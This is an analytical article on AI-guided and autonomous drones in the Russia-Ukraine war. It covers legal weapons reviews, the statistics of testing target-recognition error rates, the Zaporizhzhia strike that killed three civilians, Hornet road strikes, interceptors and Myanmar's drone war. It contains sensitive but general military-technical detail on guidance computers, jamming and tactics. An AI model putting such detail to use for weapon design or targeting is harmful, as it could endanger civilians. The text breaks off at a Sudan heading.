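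The treaty rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is older and broader. It requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe any test, and no outside body checks the reviews, which states may keep secret. But a lawyer can hardly complete a review of an autonomous drone without test results. The law forbids weapons that an army can't direct at a specific military target, and whether a detector meets that standard in a town depends partly on its error rates. The International Committee of the Red Cross also advises states to review existing weapons again after a modification that alters their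 function, and lawyers could disagree about whether retraining a detector on new winter pictures does that.

Ukraine has a human-in-the-loop principle, but its details are unclear. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, defense ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, yet Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Both can be true if the ministry has internal rules but the state has published no framework that defines the terms and sets out how to enforce them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the outlet there was clearly a need for clarity.

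Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that such rules achieve much and calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Operators please everyone when they rightly agree with the software but gain nothing when they rightly overrule it.

This leaves out that operators have good reason to look carefully, because they have to answer for any mistake they approve. But if Hoskins is even partly right, an operator might catch only half of the software's wrong proposals instead of 95 percent. An error rate of one in 50 would then lead to one wrongful attack in 100 instead of one in 1,000. To get back to one in 1,000, the software would have to err less than once in 500 times, and showing that takes about 1,500 trials without an error instead of 150.

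### Combat as the test

On a peacetime range, testers know what every vehicle is and can examine every mistake, but they have to guess what tricks a future enemy will use. In combat the enemy, the mud and the smoke are real, and neither Russia nor Ukraine can wait for years of trials while the other fields new drones every few months.

Russia treats combat as the main test of a new drone. In April, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found that civilian engineers and volunteers often develop new drones at "garage" level, and that the state expands production only after the drones have worked on the battlefield. The Molniya is one example. In combat, another Russian drone, the V2U, seemed to fly without outside signals, select targets and coordinate in groups using visual markings.

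Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons in combat, despite the ministry's rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that choose their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The only source for an earlier case is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, who told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no connection to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. According to UNITED24 Media's account of the interview, operators later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

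Such an inspection can find what the drones hit, but it may miss a victim whom others have carried away. Even if we knew that all ten drones had behaved well, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26 percent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent because it is less accurate for small samples.) That risk may be tolerable in an area with only enemy troops, but launching the same drones at a town on this evidence would be reckless.

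The most serious failures are also hard to detect in combat, because a drone that flies without a link usually leaves no record of them. Suppose an army flies 3,000 autonomous missions and learns of no wrongful attacks, but had only a one in ten chance of learning about each one. The 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks is then one in 100 missions, rather than the one in 1,000 it would be if the army learned of every attack. Combat testing is much more informative when a second drone films the strike, or when the army soon takes the ground and can inspect the site.

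The people under the flight path bear much of the risk of such tests. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones since May 2026 in and around Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front where many civilians still live.

### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 3, 2026, the Ukrainian defense adviser Serhii Beskrestnov published a picture of what he described as an autonomous version of the Molniya drone. He said that Russia had begun using it widely in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer helped, according to DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони* (2026). These detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and this version apparently sent none.

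Three days later, on the morning of July 6, a Molniya exploded at a filling station in the city. That evening the emergency service reported two people dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Головне в Україні's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих* (2026). The death toll later rose to three. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

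On August 24, *The New York Times* published an investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had examined wreckage from this attack and others. In their reconstruction, Russian operators sent the drone to the filling station, where software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks was supposed to pick the exact point to hit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarizes the newspaper's account, in which the drone never reached a tank but failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On the day of the attack, the regional governor had said that the drone hit the station's grounds.

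The investigators had several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved, and they differ in strength.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio video | A cable, or flight to a fixed point |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could process pictures on board | Whether the computer chose targets or only navigated |
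| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing views | Whether it could recognize a target |
| Code that lists types of object | The software could look for propane tanks | What it detected on this flight |

The missing antenna is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because an explosion can tear an antenna off and a fiber-optic Molniya doesn't need one. The radio silence and the more intact drones help answer both objections. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another recovered Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, with no spool of cable.

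The computer by itself doesn't settle much either, because an engineer could use it for visual navigation, terminal guidance or choosing targets. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and is easy to get from resellers. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

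The code is therefore the crucial evidence, but accounts differ on which drones it came from. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that Ukraine analyzed chips from unexploded drones. Tom's Hardware says that investigators read modules from both this attack and intact test drones. Meduza refers to the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but notes that the newspaper showed no wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules of two other drones.

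Taken together, this is strong evidence that Russia was launching drones that could pick their own aim point, and fairly strong evidence that the fatal drone was one of them. It is much weaker evidence of what the software did in the last seconds. Only a surviving log from that flight could show whether the software had detected a tank, and with what confidence, or whether the drone was still navigating toward the station when it hit the wall. LB.ua overstated the evidence in October when it said the debris showed that the drone had chosen its own target.

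The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is still far better than the evidence for some earlier claims. In 2022 a *WIRED* article suggested that Russia might have used a drone with AI targeting, the KUB-BLA, in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* found that the case for the drone's AI rested mainly on two press releases, and that the one about AI never mentioned the KUB-BLA. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had hardware and readable code. Kateryna Bondar told *The New York Times* that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

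The drone was "fully autonomous" only in choosing what to hit within a filling station that people had selected. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports experts' view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is fair if being in the loop means approving the exact target, but a person still sent an armed drone to a place where civilians buy fuel.

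For the same reason, the strike is poor evidence that software confuses civilians with soldiers. The software may have made no recognition error. The drone might have passed a test that checked only whether its detector could find propane tanks, and if it had flown a little higher, it might have hit the tanks and killed more people. A filling station is a civilian object unless an army is using it for military purposes, and no detector trained on pictures of propane tanks can tell whether an army is doing so.

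### Pilots make mistakes too

Defenders of autonomy can object that armies never ask pilots to complete 3,000 trials without an error. In August 2021, an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the military had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. That crew had a far better camera and far more time than an FPV pilot has. If people make such mistakes in good conditions, it seems unfair to reject a machine because testers can't show that it almost never errs. It would be fairer to compare its error rate with that of the people it would replace.

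Comparing the software with human pilots is reasonable, and it can make the test much shorter. If pilots on a certain mission attack wrongly once in 100 times, about 300 trials without a wrongful attack are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the software is better. If pilots do so once in 5,000 times, the test takes about 15,000 such trials. Testers can't know how many trials they need without measuring the pilots' error rate, and armies seldom measure it or publish the results.

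Ukraine has some of the footage it would need to compare pilots with autonomous software, since units upload videos of their strikes to earn points. But crews have little reason to upload their mistakes, so the collection probably makes pilots look more careful than they are. It would be better to show pilots and the software the same recorded approaches in random order, and have people who know what was there count the errors of both. The pilots should be as tired as they would be at the front, because rested volunteers in an office would make fewer errors than pilots in combat.

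Even if pilots and software made mistakes equally often, the consequences could differ. Two pilots seldom make the same mistake on the same day, but every drone with the same software can fail in the same way on the first morning of snow. If an army launches 1,000 drones a day and the software errs on average once in 1,000 attacks, there may be one wrongful attack a day, or none for 99 days and then 100 on the next. However, one software correction can fix the fault in every drone, while each new pilot has to learn to avoid the mistake.

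The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If software errs half as often per attack as pilots do but lets an army make ten times as many attacks, wrongful attacks rise fivefold. An army might still defend using the software if the alternative were unguided artillery, which can't recognize targets at all. Some pilots also attack civilians on purpose, which a test of how well they recognize targets wouldn't reveal. Software can't form that intention, but it will attack civilians if someone puts them on its target list.

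Commanders can reduce the amount of testing an autonomous drone needs by limiting where it may search for and attack targets. Over open water or in airspace closed to civilian traffic, few harmless objects resemble a target, so testers can skip most of the situations they would have to cover for a city.

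## Missions in which autonomy has replaced the pilot

In 2026 software took over much of the pilot's work in a few kinds of mission. Ukraine attacked Russian supply roads with thousands of drones that recognize vehicles, and Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that navigate by camera. If jamming, poor recognition and distrust are why armies keep pilots in other missions, these obstacles should be smaller where software has succeeded.

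### The Lancet and the trials of 2024

The first attempts disappointed both armies. In the autumn of 2023, Russia boasted that its small Lancet drone could recognize a target and home in on it, and Ukraine made the same boast about its Saker Scout. *The revolution that wasn't*, published by Breaking Defense in early 2024, reported that neither drone seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Videos of Lancet attacks had shown a moving box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024, David Hambling noticed that the box and the words had disappeared from the latest two weeks of videos, and concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it.

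Three drone specialists told Breaking Defense that this was probably right, though nobody could confirm it without Russian documents or the drone's code. One of them, Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, also doubted that working software would spread, because both armies preferred to buy many cheap drones and count on some getting through. Modules costing about $70 have since removed most of that objection.

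Ukraine was still using the technology sparingly at the end of 2024. In November, a deputy defense minister said Ukrainian manufacturers offered several dozen AI systems for drones and that the country's forces were using them in a targeted way in special operations, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The reported attack by ten drones without a pilot also dates from that year. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

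The Lancet's target lock returned, and by early 2025 Russian crews were using it in about a third of attacks. Debris from a Lancet that reportedly carried AI later fell in the middle of Kyiv, according to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*. The 2024 failure was therefore a poor guide to what the drone could do later.

### Terminal guidance on FPV drones

Software first replaced pilots on a large scale in the last seconds of FPV attacks. In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

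The distance makes this believable. By the jamming formula given earlier, a pilot's signal is only a quarter as strong at 20 kilometers as at 10, so a jammer beside the target needs much less power to block it. But Mex was comparing the guided drone with an ordinary radio drone. Some Ukrainian units were already flying fiber-optic drones that far, and a pilot with a long enough cable might have hit the tank by steering manually.

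Mex also said that the software had been trained to recognize cars and motorcycles, and that it would adjust to a car if he placed his mark from 2 or 3 kilometers away. On the basic camera described earlier, a car at that distance is smaller than one pixel. Either Mex had a better camera or the software looks for a car near the mark as the drone approaches. In the second case, the pilot chooses a place and the software chooses the car, which is close to autonomous target selection.

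According to the Reuters report, Ukraine had introduced dozens of these systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. Even if 30 systems had each been installed in 5,000 drones, the total would have been 150,000, a small share of the several million drones Ukraine was building each year. The share has probably grown since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on mid-range drones.

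Jamming remained a serious problem for FPV drones in 2026, although Axe argues that terminal guidance had largely solved the problem, which had disillusioned Jajcay. Ukrainian units were buying fiber-optic drones faster than ever that year, and they would hardly have done so if a cheap module had made jamming harmless.

### The Hornet on the supply roads

The Hornet campaign of 2026 is the best example of autonomy succeeding on a large scale. The Hornet is a small electric airplane made by Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat. Ukrainian units have flown it since the spring of 2025. Most public information about its design comes from Russian wreckage studies, which Shumlianskyi (2026) compiled in May in *American Hornet*.

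A catapult launches the Hornet drone, which has a wingspan of 2.2 meters and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms, enough to destroy a truck or a lightly armored vehicle. It usually flies low along a road at 100 to 120 kilometers per hour. Cameras help it keep to its route when satellite signals fail. Software picks out vehicles in the camera images, and the drone steers its final dive by itself once it has a target. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* adds that the drone is very quiet, so soldiers on the road have little warning.

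The First Corps Azov attacks far behind the front because each hit there destroys more supplies, an officer of the corps told TWZ in the spring of 2026. Close to the fighting, Russian soldiers carry supplies on their backs. Farther away, supplies travel by car, then truck, then trailer and train. A car might bring 40 liters of fuel to the front, while a tanker farther back carries several tons.

Russia also has more ground to protect there. The officer said Russia was posting people with shotguns every 50 meters along its most important roads. At that spacing, 200 kilometers of road would need 4,000 people on duty at a time, plus their reliefs.

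Ukrainian units divide the roads among themselves, and each sends drones to its own section in what the officer called "hunting mode". Intelligence staff tell the crews which vehicles and cargoes matter most. Because the software can do much of the searching and steering, a crew can launch several drones at once.

On September 2 a defense source confirmed to the trade publication Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the previous three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the targets as inside Russia. Most other accounts place the roads where the drones attack in occupied Ukraine, so the total probably includes strikes in both places.

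The figure of 10,000 Hornets counts drones used, not trucks destroyed, and nobody has published a hit rate. *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a total for the whole effort against Russian transport. Even if each Hornet had destroyed a vehicle, they would account for about a tenth of that total. At $5,000 to $12,000 each, they would have cost $50 million to $120 million.

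The Azov officer said the strikes had caused severe fuel shortages in Crimea and shortages in other occupied areas. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn reported in June, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, that some roads Russia had used since 2022 had become unusable. They partly credit autonomy, but also the number of drones and attacks on Russian radar and jamming equipment. Ukraine was buying more drones for these strikes. President Zelensky said in late April that contracts for mid-range strike weapons were already five times the previous year's, according to the Atlantic Council.

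The Azov corps also flies other fixed-wing drones on these missions, including a model called Darts, and the officer said any fixed-wing drone would work if modified. Range and tactics may therefore have mattered as much as the Hornet's software.

### Who approves a Hornet strike

Sources disagree about whether a person approves each Hornet strike and how much the drone depends on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (Trench Art, 2026) stresses how little the operators do. Dmitry Kuzyakin, the Russian drone designer who argued that AI can't find hidden tanks, goes furthest. In July he said that the Americans had left both choosing and destroying the target entirely to code, according to *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026).

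| Account | Who decides to strike | Link to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Azov officer in TWZ, spring 2026 | An operator, as a matter of policy, though the software could act alone | Starlink and other, secret systems |
| Shumlianskyi, May 2026 | An operator, choosing among targets the software has marked | Radio, relays or Starlink, with little need for constant contact |
| Trench Art, May 2026 | Operators give "very little help" | A radio network that Starlink seems to extend |
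| Kuzyakin in Фещук, July 2026 | Software alone | Not stated |
| Defense source in Rozouvan, September 2026 | Mostly "AI guidance and targeting", with no word on approval | Not stated |

Most of these accounts can be true together. A drone can find a truck and steer into it with little help while a person still presses a button between those steps. The Azov officer described this arrangement and added that the corps did not want to rely too much on AI. But one corps's policy doesn't apply to every unit that flies the drone, and an operator who loses the link can't approve a strike.

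The maker's position also suggests that a human approves attacks. In April a source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the company doesn't support fully autonomous selection or attack of targets. The source was discussing the company's Bumblebee drone, which they said was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". The Azov officer's statement that the Hornet can act alone is hard to reconcile with this, unless the company supplies the function but discourages its use.

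Kuzyakin's account is the weakest. He gave it on Russian state media while accusing the drones of hitting civilian buses, and wreckage can show what the software can do but not whether a person approved a strike. In October he described the same drone as running preset algorithms rather than "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a preset algorithm can choose a target, but the first makes the drone sound uncontrollable and the second primitive. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that AI's role in the decision to strike is hard to establish and that the maker declined to comment.

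The heavy losses under the satellite restrictions of November 2026 suggest that many mid-range drones needed a connection. But a standard Hornet cruises below the speed cap of about 160 kilometers per hour and would exceed it only in its final dive, when the software is steering anyway. The restrictions should therefore have hurt faster drones more, including any Hornets that units had fitted with stronger engines.

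RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, concluded in July that Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep up with autonomous guidance, which it said removes the need for a link to the operator. This is true of the final attack, but not of a campaign in which operators look at the picture and approve the target, because they need a link until then.

The Hornet has other limits. Russian observers saw some miss because the automatic dive didn't account for small obstacles. By June, Russian forces were showing signs of adapting to mid-range strikes, according to the Atlantic Council. In early December, Kryzhanivska reported a Ukrainian officer's view that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms could no longer disrupt supplies. The officer thought that FPV drones and aircraft with warheads of 20 kilograms or more now caused most of the disruption. If so, the Hornet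 may be past its most effective months, more because of its small warhead than its software.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone destroys other drones in the air. In 2025 most Ukrainian interceptors were still essentially FPV drones, which a pilot steers by video. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that these interceptors lacked the AI of Merops, an interceptor from Schmidt's company. That autumn Ukraine's deputy defense minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that no fully automatic interceptor existed yet but Ukraine was close to finishing one, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

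Russia then made the pilot's task much harder by adding jet engines to its long-range attack drones. It launched 300 jet drones in June 2026, about 1,500 in July, and about 800 in four days at the end of August, according to Meduza (2026). President Zelensky said on September 28 that Ukraine was shooting down 57 percent of them. The newest model, the Geran-5, flies 150 kilometers per hour faster than the one before it. *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026) quotes an engineer who therefore wanted to attack it from the front instead of chasing it.

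Jet drones are difficult for a human pilot to intercept because of the speeds involved. Suppose the drone flies at 600 kilometers per hour and the interceptor at 300. The interceptor cannot catch it from behind, and head-on the two approach each other at 900 kilometers per hour, or 250 meters per second. If the target becomes visible at 500 meters, the pilot has two seconds to aim. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, the target is 50 meters closer than it looks. Software on board the interceptor avoids that delay.

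On December 8, 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a Geran-5 head-on, using a new system from Perennial Autonomy. The software had to detect the target, predict where the two aircraft would meet, and correct the course in the last seconds. *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says* (Laichter, 2026) reports that no human operator can currently do this at such speeds. The announcement didn't give the interception's date, place or unit, or the number of failed attempts, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

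Two days earlier, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi had said that Ukraine was now shooting down 80 percent of the jet drones, as Fenbert (2026) reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. If the two official figures are comparable, the share getting through fell by more than half in ten weeks, from 43 to 20 percent. Autonomous interceptors can't account for much of that drop if the ministry was still announcing their successes one at a time. Ukraine also uses missiles and other weapons against jet drones.

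Software can recognize targets more easily in the sky than on the ground. A drone seen against clouds has no bushes, sheds or wrecks around it, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights. The software could still attack a Ukrainian aircraft, and debris can kill people below, but failing to intercept an attacking drone may lead to more deaths than a mistaken interception.

DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns with software that detects people and follows them automatically. The BBC reported that the company had not enabled automatic fire. A representative named Vadym said the software might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, and the company wanted more experience from ground troops before letting the gun fire by itself.

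### Long-range drones that find their own way

Most long-range drones attack buildings, depots and other fixed sites. They need to navigate without a pilot but don't have to recognize a target, so armies have accepted this kind of autonomy for decades. The main recent change is that visual navigation has become cheap. The control unit that handles it in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work, according to the study by Molfar and AIN.

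Russia has put a visual navigation computer into its jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones. The navigation relies on map images taken from Google, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

Moving targets are harder to hit than fixed ones, because a truck's position is out of date by the time a drone has flown 200 kilometers. Molfar and AIN point out that an attacker must either maintain a long-distance link, by satellite or through a chain of relays, or let the drone search for the target itself. Ukraine has had Starlink, but Russia has no equivalent and so has a stronger reason to develop full autonomy.

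Russia has also tried guiding long-range drones remotely. In October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described how long-range Russian drones over Kyiv carried cameras and formed a mesh network, in which each drone passes on the signals of the others. A distant operator could guide a drone to its target much as an FPV pilot does. RBC-Ukraine had reported live guidance of Russian drones in the spring.

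Ukraine apparently does something similar for its most important targets. Rozouvan reported that a Russian security source told the state news agency TASS in September that most Ukrainian drones flew preset routes, but some sent against valuable targets were still under active control. Both armies therefore seem to put a person back in control when they can get a link and the target is valuable enough.

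Ukraine is also unwilling to let its long-range drones choose their own targets. The Kyiv Independent judged in 2025 that there was no chance of this any time soon, because the drones spend too long over Russian cities and civilians.

### Groups of drones

A person who launches many autonomous drones would get more out of them if the drones coordinated themselves. There is evidence of this on both sides, but none of a large swarm. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov said that Ukrainian forces had several times detected one early model of Russian AI drone in groups of two to six, which suggested to him that it carried swarm software, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025). The Azov corps has published a video in which one fixed-wing drone watches a target while another hits it. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer coordinates small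 groups of drones, but people decide whether to fire.

In a swarm, drones divide the targets among themselves, and if one is shot down, another takes over its task. Drones can fly together without being a swarm. Six drones with the same route and launch time will look coordinated even if they exchange no information, and a single crew can direct one drone to film another. The visual markings on Russia's V2U drones are better evidence of coordination than the size of the groups, because the markings would let the drones recognize each other without a radio. But nobody has publicly shown that a V2U changed its target because of what another one did.

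From what is known, the ten drones near Chasiv Yar don't meet this standard either. Each could have searched and attacked alone. This may matter little to an attacker, since ten independent drones can also overwhelm a position. They are only less efficient, because several may attack the same truck.

### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

Russia has gone further than Ukraine in letting drones attack without a person watching. Its V2U drones hit filling stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026), and an autonomous drone killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia in July. The same article cites Beskrestnov's interview with DOU, a Ukrainian technology publication. He said such a drone doesn't need a particular target, because its operators can send it in a certain direction and tell it to look for a warehouse.

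Other defenses can stop these drones even though jamming can't. In July, interceptor crews shot down an AI-equipped Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026).

On December 2, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet drones that used autonomous guidance. One hit a parking area beside the National Opera, burning more than a dozen cars and damaging the German embassy across the street. The next day another hit a shopping center and killed at least four people, and one more died when a drone struck an apartment building, according to vlasti.net's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The nine deaths in the headline of Shandra (2026), *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*, may not all have occurred in Kyiv. They may include the six people killed by a cruise missile at a bus station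 in Kharkiv on December 2.

Ukrainian jamming has made Russian drones' behavior less predictable. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two layers of electronic warfare protect Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and the other against radio control, but that drones that need neither still get through. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying on December 2 that the jamming was forcing drones to choose targets with their on-board systems. He told the *Financial Times* that a jammed drone normally keeps searching until it runs out of fuel, but that one with a different program strikes wherever it is.

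If he is right, software replaced the pilot over Kyiv partly because Ukraine had cut the pilot's link to the drone. This left the attacker unable to pick a particular building, though it may not have made things any better for the people living there.

Kryzhanivska says the guidance runs on small computers that cost about $100. According to Molfar and AIN, computers of this class are enough for visual navigation and for following an object that an operator has selected. For finding and classifying targets, they describe more expensive modules like the one in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. The use of $100 computers therefore doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv recognized their targets. Some of them may have carried a more expensive module, or the $100 computers may have needed to detect only something as simple as a large building.

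Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, believes that Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test its drones. According to Kryzhanivska's summary of his view, the 60 to 65 jet drones that attacked Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours served to calibrate optical guidance, and residents' videos showed Russia what the drones had hit. Daylight suits ordinary cameras, and Russia surely learns from every attack, but it also has other reasons to attack by day. Ukraine's economy minister put the cost of an air-raid alert at $45 million for every hour that businesses stop, according to Rushton. Luzghin is inferring Russia's purpose, and nobody has published Russian orders or test data that would confirm it.

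### What these missions have in common

Missions in which software has replaced the pilot tend to share five conditions: the pilot has no usable link to the drone or one that is too slow, the target looks distinctive, the background is plain, the target is worth much more than the drone, and the attacker can tolerate mistakes. No mission meets all five perfectly, and fighting in trenches and forests meets hardly any.

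| Mission | Link to a pilot | Target and background | Cost of hitting the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting jet drones | Too slow for a head-on attack | An aircraft against the sky | Usually low |
| Trucks far behind the front | Long, and dependent on satellites or relays | A vehicle on an open road | A civilian vehicle |
| Last stretch of an FPV attack | Often fails near the target | An object the pilot has already chosen | Limited by the pilot's choice |
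| Russian strikes on Kyiv | Jammed | A large building in a crowded city | Civilian deaths, which Russia seems to accept |
| Trenches and forests | Cable often works | Hidden people and vehicles among trees | Possibly the attacker's own troops |

Armies seem to try autonomy mainly because they lack a link to the drone, since both sides return to live control when they can. How much they automate then depends partly on what the target looks like. On an open road, software can find a truck well enough to save the operator most of the work, but Azov still wants a person to approve the strike, and its operators usually have the link they need to do so. In a head-on interception, nobody has time to approve the final correction, and few people would want to.

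An attacker that tolerates errors can use drones that recognize targets poorly. Molfar and AIN argue that even if the software errs 25 percent of the time, Russia can compensate by sending more drones. To get 75 correct attacks, it would launch 100 drones instead of 75, a modest extra expense. In a city, the other 25 will often hit civilians. An attacker that cared about civilians would weigh those deaths when deciding whether to use the weapon. Russia's repeated use of such drones over cities suggests indifference, or in some cases that civilians were the intended target. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) reports that 13 residents were killed and more than 160 injured in Kyiv in the last full week of September, though not all the drones involved were autonomous.

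Conditions near the front favor a human pilot. The targets there are a few soldiers in a dugout or a man with a backpack, so a hit is worth less than one on a fuel tanker. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, because they are hardest for Russian drones to detect in those conditions. Software that could find these soldiers would also have to distinguish them from the attacker's own, who may be a few hundred meters away in similar clothing. A pilot is also often close enough to control the drone by cable instead of radio.

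## Drone choices in wars outside Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine jam heavily and build drones by the million. Most other armies and armed groups that have fought with drones since 2020 faced less jamming or had less money or fewer parts. Even so, most of them relied on drones that a person steers or that fly to preset coordinates.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and hundreds of armed groups now fight it. With no aircraft, many of these groups bought Chinese agricultural drones and used them to drop mortar rounds. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, records more than 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance between December 2021 and mid-2025. Drones probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs in Operation 1027, an offensive that began in late 2023, according to *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold,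 2026). Arnold uses "large swarms" to mean many drones in the air at once, not drones that coordinate themselves.

The regime had few jammers at the time, but it later distributed Russian and Chinese models in bulk. ACLED reports that by mid-2025, almost all the regime's major bases had jammers that could block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 meters, while most resistance drones could use only three. At the regime's request, China also began restricting exports of drones and parts in November 2024. The price of an agricultural drone has risen from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250.

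Higher prices and jamming made each other worse, because a drone that drops bombs is cheap to use only if it survives many flights. A $3,000 drone that survives 100 flights costs $30 per flight. If the price rises to $6,250 and jammers bring the drone down after five flights, each flight costs $1,250.

Some resistance fighters responded to jamming by using fewer drones. A small group in the Sagaing region lost seven to jammers and went back to fighting on foot. In the battle for the town of Falam, the regime's besieged troops left their jammers on, and the attackers took the base with small arms.

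Arnold writes that the resistance did not switch to fiber-optic drones, even during 2025, and suspects complacency. That explanation seems harsh, because China, the obvious supplier of cable, was closing its border to drone parts.

The regime didn't have that problem. A spokesperson for an armed group in southern Shan State said the regime and an allied militia used FPV drones controlled through fiber-optic cable in February, apparently of 2026, according to Burma News International's *Junta launches suicide drone attacks on villages in Mawkmai*. The spokesperson speaks for one side, but fighters had captured five of the drones, and a spool of cable is easy to identify.

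The regime's kamikaze drones probably circle while a person looks for a target. ACLED writes that they hover, identify targets and then "launch their own attacks", which sounds like autonomous target selection, but its report gives no evidence that they attack without an operator.

Resistance drones remained dangerous, and in December 2026 an FPV drone hit one of the regime's Mi-17 transport helicopters, according to Militarnyi's *Rebel FPV Drone Struck Russian-Made Mi-17 Belonging to Myanmar’s Military Junta* (2026). By then the regime's drones faced jamming too. In September, local military sources said that the Arakan Army, one of the strongest resistance groups, was using electronic warfare to bring down drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base (Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*).

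### Sudan

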